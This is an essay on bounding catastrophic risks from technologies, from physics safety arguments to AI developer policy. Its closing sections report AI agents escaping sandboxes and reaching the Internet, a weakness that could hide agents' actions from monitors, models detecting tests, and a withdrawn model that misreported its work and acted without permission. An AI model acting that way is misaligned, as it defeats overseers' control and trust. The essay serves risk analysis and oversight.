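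In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, however, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent found no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report, which argues that the fire goes out but assigns no probability to that argument being wrong. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

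The calculation worked because physicists could list the reactions that might occur in hot air and knew the laws governing them. They did not know one important number, but they could set an upper limit on it. Freitas used the same strategy to calculate how fast self-copying machines could consume the biosphere without overheating it.

### Experiments that nature has already run

Particle colliders raised a similar worry, but this time the physics was uncertain. These machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light to find out what the particles are made of. Some people feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Others feared that it might make space collapse into a lower-energy state, in a bubble that would expand at the speed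 of light.

Such collisions already occur in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated their number in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, written for CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). About 250,000 cosmic rays that can match or exceed the energy of an LHC collision strike the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed. The two main LHC detectors were expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions each. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about a hundred thousand times on Earth, and about 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

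This settles the question for the expanding bubble, because a bubble from any of those collisions would have spread across large parts of the universe. It is less conclusive for black holes and strangelets. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving very fast and may pass through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a new particle might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

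Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, two groups of physicists used evidence from cosmic rays to set an upper limit on the risk from strangelets. One group, led by Arnon Dar, put the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life at no more than two in a hundred million, a bound it called "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone did not justify approving it. The other group's most cautious bound corresponded to 60,000 expected deaths. That group had originally claimed a comfortable margin of error, but dropped the claim after Kent's criticism.

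Dar's group also said that its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But a risk of two in a hundred million per decade adds up to about 63% over that time, so the bound did not rule out a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth.

Kent looked for a better standard in British rules for nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it is below one in a million a year. A typical accident would kill about five people. Lowering the limit in proportion to the number of deaths gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for an accident that would kill everyone, and he thought one could argue for 10⁻²² if future generations count. Alvaro de Rujula, one of the physicists in Dar's group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population. But anyone who rejects that calculation needs another way to explain why a one in a million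 risk of killing everyone is worse than the same risk of killing one person.

Kent said that these figures are bounds rather than estimates. The real risk could be zero, and would be if current theories are correct. He complained that physicists had judged the bounds by their own sense of what counts as small.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, made a stronger case that the LHC was safe. The standard view is that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost immediately, but they also considered what would happen if it didn't. Most such black holes would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would stop charged ones made by cosmic rays, and both have survived, which is evidence that charged black holes do no harm. A dangerous black hole would have to be both stable and neutral, and no known theory predicts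 one.

Giddings and Mangano assumed that a stable black hole could exist. Theories that allow colliders to make black holes have extra dimensions of space, which strengthen gravity below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the solar system would come to its natural end first. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, which are stars dense enough to stop even electrically neutral black holes. But astronomers can see white dwarfs that have survived for more than a billion years. Together, the two arguments cover every possible distance, and both apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

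At each uncertain point, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to safety, such as the fastest possible black hole growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. CERN's own summary claimed more than they did. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap black holes from cosmic rays in all scenarios, while the CERN review cited the planet's survival as if that were enough to show safety. A CERN committee called the result a "proof".

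A natural experiment gives a good bound on a risk when nature has done the same thing far more often than people plan to, under conditions at least as dangerous, and when a disaster would have left visible damage. For the LHC, the comparison with the Earth did not quite meet these conditions, so physicists needed a long technical paper about stars to meet them.

### What survival can show

People can learn something from having survived a danger even if they don't know what it was. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival to set an upper bound on the total risk of human extinction from natural causes, including causes that scientists have not discovered. According to the polycatastrophic claim, people cannot set this kind of bound for technology.

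If the risk of extinction is μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of one in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, it would have a 10% chance, so the risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and its survival suggests a risk below one in 870,000 a year.

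Only species that survive can calculate their own extinction rates, so a long record of survival may reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. They found that luck distorts the result little if that time can vary. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly and would look back on a short history, so humanity's long history is evidence against such danger. In their simplest model, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop. The bias becomes severe only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, which they think is implausible.

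If the annual risk p of a catastrophe is constant, the chance of t years without one is (1 − p)^t. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the risk at 95% confidence. The bound holds only if the danger has not increased over time. The method is much weaker for a new technology because its record is short.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual risk still allowed |
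|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% |

The world has gone about 80 years without a global nuclear war since the first atomic bombs. That record alone is consistent with a risk as high as 3.7% a year, at which a war would be more likely than not within 19 years. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe or a change in the technology.

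Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence that a technology can't cause extinction, because anyone able to check will find that humanity has survived, whether the technology was safe or people were lucky. A clean record is better evidence against a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, since that would leave plenty of witnesses.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised the same problem for colliders. If cosmic rays often destroyed planets, every living observer would still be on a planet that had escaped. They tried to avoid this bias by using the Earth's formation date. They argued that if planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen to a planet less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an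 argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that this argument contains a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first five billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about that rate.

### Asking experts

When there is no calculation, natural experiment or long record, people can still ask experts what they expect. The most elaborate attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), about half of its 170 participants were experts on particular risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events in the near future. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then debated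 with the other group, and could revise their numbers at each stage. Many spent dozens of hours on this.

One question was whether an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. After the debate, the median superforecaster put the chance at 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The median expert put it at 8% by 2050 and about 10% by 2100.

The groups disagreed more about the worst outcomes. Clancy converted their answers into annual risks for a future in which such pathogens are easier to make. The experts' figures implied about 20 times as many deaths as the superforecasters', and 140 times the risk of extinction. In one version of Clancy's model, using the experts' figures, speeding up science does more harm than good for anyone who values humanity's future at more than a hundred years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, they would have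 to value the future vastly more for the risk to outweigh the benefits.

The same gap appeared for AI. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

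It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered within a year or two, and the experts may have chosen to study these dangers because they already feared them. The two groups did about equally well overall on the tournament's short-term questions that have since been resolved. Both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters but calls the tournament's forecasts the best available, not necessarily correct.

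*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such numbers. People who manage risks often have to rely on imprecise, contested judgements, and they cannot avoid this when doing nothing is itself a choice. That is a good reason to ask experts for estimates, but an estimate is not a bound. If the median estimate is 3%, half the experts gave 3% or more, and nobody has shown that any of the experts is wrong.

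### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a careful bound may rest on a mistake, which was Global Challenges' objection to experts' tiny probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put that objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion if an argument is sound and one in ten thousand if it is seriously flawed, and the chance of such a flaw is one in a thousand. The sound case contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total probability, and the flawed case contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure calculated in the argument.

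A lower calculated probability would hardly reduce the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. If the argument behind that number had the same chance of a flaw, and the same risk if flawed, the total risk would still be one in ten million.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is probably not too pessimistic. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite suggests they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1–2% of doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. The Dar group's argument about strangelets has around 30 steps, and even if each had only a one in ten thousand chance of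 error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

The mistake may lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. His theory left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. In 1954, physicists at the American laboratory that had correctly concluded that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the ingredients. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

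Ord and colleagues reject the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The researchers accept that their argument might be wrong, but even someone who thought it 90% likely to be wrong should make a large correction. If the argument would raise a probability from one in a billion to one in a million, a 10% chance that it is right still raises it to about one in ten million.

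The hardest number to justify is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculated the limit for the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a reason. A physicist might answer that most errors about black holes would still leave the Earth intact. That seems right, but that argument could also be flawed.

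That reassurance is weaker for other technologies. If one in a thousand safety arguments is flawed, and a flaw in the argument for a mirror bacterium would leave a 10% chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is one in ten thousand, a thousand times higher than in the example above. The same reasoning applies to safety cases, the structured arguments that some AI developers now write.

Adding a second argument helps far more than making the first more precise. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's paper is strong for this reason, since an error about evaporation would still leave its arguments about charge and about white dwarfs. But arguments about the same technology often share assumptions. Kent noted that the cosmic-ray bounds on strangelets used some of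 the same theory as the theoretical reasons to doubt that strangelets exist, so the two were not independent.

### When the largest events dominate

Heavy tails cause a different problem, because the average harm may depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the record. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event kills more than x people is (m/x)^α, where m is the death toll of the smallest event counted. A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the average is αm/(α − 1). When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because the chance of larger events falls too slowly to keep it finite.

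Real disasters cannot kill more people than exist, so the average death toll has to be finite, but it is still hard to estimate. Suppose that α is 0.5, the smallest event kills 1,000 people, and no event can kill more than 8 billion. Half of all events then kill fewer than 4,000 people, but the average is 5.7 million. About 95% of that average comes from the one event in 280 that kills more than 80 million. A record of a hundred events would have about a 70% chance of including no event that large.

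The average also depends heavily on α. It is about 1.4 million deaths if α is 0.6 and about 23 million if α is 0.4. A small set of old records is rarely enough to distinguish between such values.

In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years, each of which killed at least 1,000 people. The distribution of deaths had such a heavy tail that its average would be infinite without a cap, so they used the world's population as the cap. Ancient death tolls are very rough, but the result held when they randomly altered the figures. They concluded that a single forecast of how many people the next pandemic will kill is nearly worthless, and that governments should take the tail into account and act early.

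In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a more drastic conclusion about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that living standards fall to a tenth of today's, a 0.1% chance that they fall to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that they fall to a thousandth, and so on. Suppose also that people regard each step as ten times worse than the one before. Every step then adds the same amount to the expected loss. There is no last step, so the total is infinite, and a society that acted on it would pay almost anything to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman argued that limited data can leave people with probabilities of extreme loss that shrink this slowly, even when the underlying process rarely produces extremes.

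William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the loss grows without limit as living standards approach zero. If people regard extinction as terrible but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite. He also pointed out that societies do not spend unlimited sums to avoid very small risks of extinction, such as those from asteroids.

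Nordhaus seems right about the infinity. Weitzman had already accepted that a limit on the loss would remove it, but he worried that the answer would then depend on where the limit was set. In the example above, a limit at a hundredth of today's living standards leaves two steps, and a limit at a ten-thousandth leaves four, which doubles the expected loss. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore give almost any answer if nobody can justify the worst case it assumes.

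### What carries over to new technologies

Physical calculation is most useful for dry self-copying machines. Engineers would know the energy and materials such a machine needs, as Konopinski and his colleagues knew the reactions of nitrogen, and could assume the worst about anything they did not know. It is much less useful for organisms, because ecological limits stop their growth long before physical limits would. For AI, a calculation can put an upper bound on the number of copies that the world's processors could run, but not on what those copies would do. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents could act on credentials that one other agent had found.

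Natural experiments are of some use in biotechnology. Microbes have been exchanging and altering their genes for billions of years, so a small change to a common bacterium has quite possibly happened before without disaster. But evolution favours viruses that spread, so natural history provides little evidence about a virus designed to kill as many people as possible. Mirror bacteria have never evolved. Free-living dry machines and artificial intelligence have no close natural counterpart.

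A track record can limit the risk of an activity that people repeat many times in much the same way, such as routine work with weakened bacteria. Ord and colleagues suggest also using it to test models of larger accidents, by checking whether they correctly predict the smaller, more frequent ones. If a model predicts one minor laboratory infection every ten years and there are ten a year, nobody should trust its predictions about epidemics. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence for the model than a wrong one is against it, because in a heavy-tailed distribution the small events are a poor guide to the largest. With AI, a record also goes out of date quickly, because safe operation of one AI model is limited evidence about a more capable successor.

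Experts can guess at the consequences of any technology, even one that nobody has invented. For a breakthrough that has not happened yet, their forecasts may be the only evidence. But superforecasters and experts disagree most about the risk of extinction, where a bound would matter most.

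## What to do when no limit can be shown

People still have to decide whether to fund a laboratory or train an AI model when nobody can show a limit to the harm that might result. They often know the benefits much better than the worst case. Suppose a ten-year research programme on viruses will produce treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, or a million in all. It also carries a small chance of an accident, and nobody can show that the accident would kill fewer than the world's eight billion people.

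### Three rules for one decision

One rule is to maximise expected value, here by comparing the lives saved with the expected number of deaths. With eight billion lives at stake, the programme is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is below one in 8,000. The decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody has justified. An analyst who puts the chance at one in a million expects 8,000 deaths and approves the programme, while another who puts it at one in a thousand expects eight million deaths and rejects it.

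Maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst outcome, needs no probabilities. The worst outcome is that everyone dies if the programme goes ahead, and that a million patients die if it doesn't. Maximin therefore rejects the programme even if the chance of an accident is one in a trillion. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, defended the rule only when people lack reliable probabilities, face an outcome they cannot accept, and care fairly little about what they would gain by taking the risk. Here the gain is a million lives, which people would care about a great deal, so on Gardiner's account maximin probably doesn't apply.

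In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues proposed a narrower rule. They would forbid an action only if it might cause irreversible harm that can spread through the whole world. Anyone who wants to take such an action would first have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local.

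The three rules disagree about some versions of the programme:

| Rule | Accident could kill 2 million people in one city; estimated chance one in a million | Accident could kill everyone; estimated chance one in a million | Accident could kill everyone; estimated chance one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Go ahead | Go ahead | Stop |
| Avoid the worst outcome | Stop | Stop | Stop |
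| Forbid systemic, irreversible harm | Go ahead | Stop | Stop |

Taleb and his colleagues defend the middle column by pointing out that people take risks repeatedly. If the programme has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everybody, it is worth approving on expected value, since it saves a million lives and causes 800,000 expected deaths. But if governments approve 50 such programmes a year, the chance that one of them kills everybody within a century is about 39%.

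The difficulty is deciding which harms could be systemic. Taleb and his colleagues applied their rule to genetically modified crops, whose genes can spread, but generally not to nuclear power. Farmers had been growing such crops since 1996, and in 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods made from them were riskier to eat than other foods. Taleb and his colleagues could fairly reply that twenty years without a disaster are weak evidence against a rare one, but then it is hard to see what evidence would ever justify lifting the ban.

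### The risks of doing nothing

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including inaction. It forbids the virus programme because an accident might start a pandemic, but also forbids cancelling it because patients might die without the treatments. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks.

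The narrower rule avoids most of this objection. A million deaths from existing diseases would be terrible but would not end civilisation, so only going ahead with the programme carries a systemic risk. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues estimate that the natural risk of extinction is also low, probably below one in 87,000 a year. A technology with a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year would carry almost nine times that risk.

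The reply fails when inaction is also a systemic risk. If another group may release an engineered virus, and the programme is the only likely source of a vaccine, the rule forbids both going ahead and stopping. Sunstein himself accepted a form of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also weigh the drawbacks of the precautions. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a society should give up for protection.

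### Clancy's model of the returns to science

Clancy tries to weigh both sides of this question in one calculation, comparing a world in which science continues as usual with one in which it stops for a year. He assumes that biology will soon let small groups make dangerous new viruses, and that this will add *d* to everyone's annual chance of dying from then on. Pausing science for a year delays the start of this period by a year.

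The pause also delays the benefits. Clancy estimates that research takes about 20 years to become technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. A year of science then raises incomes by about 0.25% and life expectancy by about ten weeks.

He introduces the model with a parent who wants a good life for a child and a grandchild. Each extra year of danger puts two lifetimes at risk, because a child who dies will never have the grandchild. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit from the extra science. If *x* is the proportional gain in the grandchild's lifetime welfare from higher income and *y* is the gain from longer life, the costs and benefits balance when

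2*d* = *x* + *y*.

Clancy puts *x* at about 0.125% and *y* at about 0.26%, so *d* is about 0.19% a year at the break-even point. The first version of his full model gives 0.15%, and his preferred version gives 0.12%.

He then derives *d* from the tournament in which superforecasters and experts predicted catastrophes. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of death of 0.0021% a year, equivalent to an additional pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 in 2021 every 48 years. The experts' answers imply 0.0385%, or one every two and a half years. Even the experts' figure is only a quarter of the break-even value in the first version of the model. In that version, a dollar spent on science does 326 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year if the superforecasters are right, and 239 times as much if the experts are.

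These results leave out extinction. The experts' answers imply an annual extinction risk of 0.0228% from engineered viruses, and the superforecasters' answers imply about 0.0002%. With the experts' figure, one version of the model favours a pause if humanity's future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. If that threshold rises in proportion as the risk falls, then with the superforecasters' figure the future would have to be worth well over 10,000 years of present welfare.

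Which group is right hardly matters for ordinary pandemics, but it can decide the answer for extinction. The experts' figures come from only 14 biosecurity specialists, and Clancy had to make many assumptions to convert their forecasts into annual risks. His model helps show what people would have to believe to favour a pause, but it does not set an upper limit on the harm, because its worst case is itself a forecast.

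Faster progress might reduce the total danger. Clancy describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period. For example, a risk of 0.2% a year for 100 years adds up to about 18%. If faster growth raised the annual risk to 0.3% but ended the danger after 50 years, the total would be about 14%. This works only if safety improves as expected, and people would have to take the extra risk before finding out whether it does.

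### Control comes easily only at first

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when people know little about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

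Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover and correct easily, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A city that plans to buy ten small power stations, for example, can stop after the second if it turns out badly. The advice is much less useful for a technology that copies itself, since even the first mistake may be impossible to correct.

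Mirror bacteria are a partial exception to Collingridge's dilemma, because scientists foresaw a serious danger before anyone could make one and while few people's jobs depended on the work. AI is closer to the usual case. OpenAI's business already depended on releasing ever more capable models when it learned what hundreds of its agents could do together.

### Making a limit instead of finding one

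People can also build a limit into a technology or the way they use it. Physical containment limits an accident as long as the barrier holds. In practice, engineers can usually show only that the barrier is unlikely to fail, which bounds the probability of an escape but not its consequences. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She died, and her mother caught the disease but survived. Vaccination and quarantine stopped the disease from spreading further, but there may be no such defence against a new organism.

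Extra barriers, like extra safety arguments, help most if they fail for different reasons. If three independent barriers each fail once in a hundred attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But a shared fault that disables all three once in a thousand attempts raises the chance of an escape to about one in a thousand.

An AI system may also look for faults in the barrier that contains it. In September 2026 OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from their sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), move between systems and reach the live Internet. OpenAI said it had found no route to the Internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring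 about these agents, but a more capable model might find a route they missed.

A design that cannot copy itself unaided gives a stronger limit, because it restricts how large and widespread the harm can be, however likely an accident is. Drexler's desktop factory has this property. Biologists try to give it to bacteria by making them depend on a nutrient that only the laboratory supplies. American guidelines for one safeguard of this kind require that fewer than one in 100 million bacteria survive without the nutrient. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria, so a strain that barely met the standard could leave 10,000 survivors. Like any safe design, one that cannot copy itself also gives no protection against people who choose not to use it.

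Drug companies use staged release, testing a product on a few people before giving it to many. Suppose 100 people take a new drug and none suffers serious harm. The company can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3% per person, so in a next trial of 1,000 people it should expect at most about 30 serious harms. If there are none, the limit on the risk falls to about 0.3%, and the company should again expect at most about 30 in a trial of 10,000. A rule that stops the release at the first serious harm can therefore limit the damage at each stage.

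Testing in stages assumes that harm appears before the next stage begins and affects only the people in the trial. With a virus that spreads from person to person, the first stage alone might cause a catastrophe. A test of an AI model may also be misleading if the model detects the test and behaves differently in ordinary use.

A moratorium on an experiment limits the probability of harm, even if nobody knows how bad that harm could be. But the limit lasts only while everyone complies. Suppose that each laboratory able to do the experiment has a 1% chance of breaking the ban in any year. The chance that the ban holds for ten years is about 60% with five such laboratories and less than 1% with 50. A ban therefore gets weaker as the technology gets cheaper and more laboratories become able to do the experiment.

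In a 1955 passage that Clancy quotes, von Neumann doubted that people could ban only the harmful parts of science. He wrote that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and that any separation would probably last less than a decade. Biologists' moratoria have often been shorter. In January 2012, researchers who had altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets agreed to pause their work for 60 days, but resumed it about a year later. Clancy replies that even a few years' delay might be very valuable if AI is about to transform society, because better defences could arrive in that time.

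### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Scientists have called for a moratorium on making mirror cells, to start before anyone is able to make one. Exempting single mirror molecules limits how much research would be given up, but it makes the boundary hard to draw. A mirror ribosome, for example, could make mirror proteins for medicine, but a mirror cell would also need one. Governments have so far produced little policy, so the limit depends mainly on researchers' restraint.

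AI developers rely mostly on staged release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three early company policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are too weak. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" capability must also have them during development. The company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a board committee.

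The thresholds trigger precautions but don't quantify the remaining risk. Developers also have to update them as models become more capable. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was out of date and was rewriting it.

By then the Hugging Face attack had led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays to research. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

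OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the Internet. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses on 22 October, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked this claim.

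OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Internal tests found the problem before the public had the model, which is how staged release should work. But the company hoped to train later models from the same base.

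#### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries commonly use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested them for AI. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

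The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines for training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. Under the guidelines, developers should, for example, avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises tests, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. An alert should be able to pause a run automatically before harm occurs. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply when the company or the public uses a finished model.

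The proposal requires a developer to argue that training is safe before continuing, which shifts the burden of proof in the direction Taleb and his colleagues want. But "acceptably safe" is a much lower standard than near-certainty, and the company that profits from the model writes the argument.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to put six people inside the company for four months to test four claims, including that training had not given models a reason to subvert their developers. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman promised in September, when he said they would have the same access as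 employees. Two days after the agreements, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and from there to public release. It also said that developers should train frontier models without live Internet access.

On 30 November OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI surpasses human intelligence and for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

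OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Like the Epoch index, perplexity can improve smoothly while a particular ability jumps. Reinforcement learning might also add dangerous abilities without making a model better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, and those would have to detect such jumps.

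### Competition and the cost of delay

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the world may be no safer if the rival builds the same thing a few months later. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows for this by letting the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

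The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage, but they were short. At the recent pace of the Epoch index, a company falls about half a point behind in an 11-day pause and would fall about eight points behind in a six-month pause, so a company that accepts the shorter pause might not accept the longer one.

Common rules would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI supports shared standards partly for this reason, saying that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it often doesn't know what standards other laboratories follow. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, and suggests that Anthropic, which was ahead at the time, could meanwhile hold back its own largest models until a rival caught up. Some of the rules are already law. In May, OpenAI (2026)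 explained how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, and competition could still weaken those.

Delay can also cause deaths. Postponing the virus programme by a year would cause 100,000 deaths if its treatments came a year later. The delay would still be worthwhile on average if researchers used the year for a study that had at least a one in 80,000 chance of revealing, and so preventing, an accident that would kill everyone. The delay would save nobody if the study could not detect the danger.

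What people do during a pause therefore matters at least as much as how long it lasts. OpenAI used its 11-day pause to look for weaknesses, and found and repaired several. A ban on mirror cells could last for decades and still allow scientists to test how mirror molecules interact with the immune system. If nobody has imagined the danger, scientists have no particular study to do, and it is much harder to say when a pause should end.
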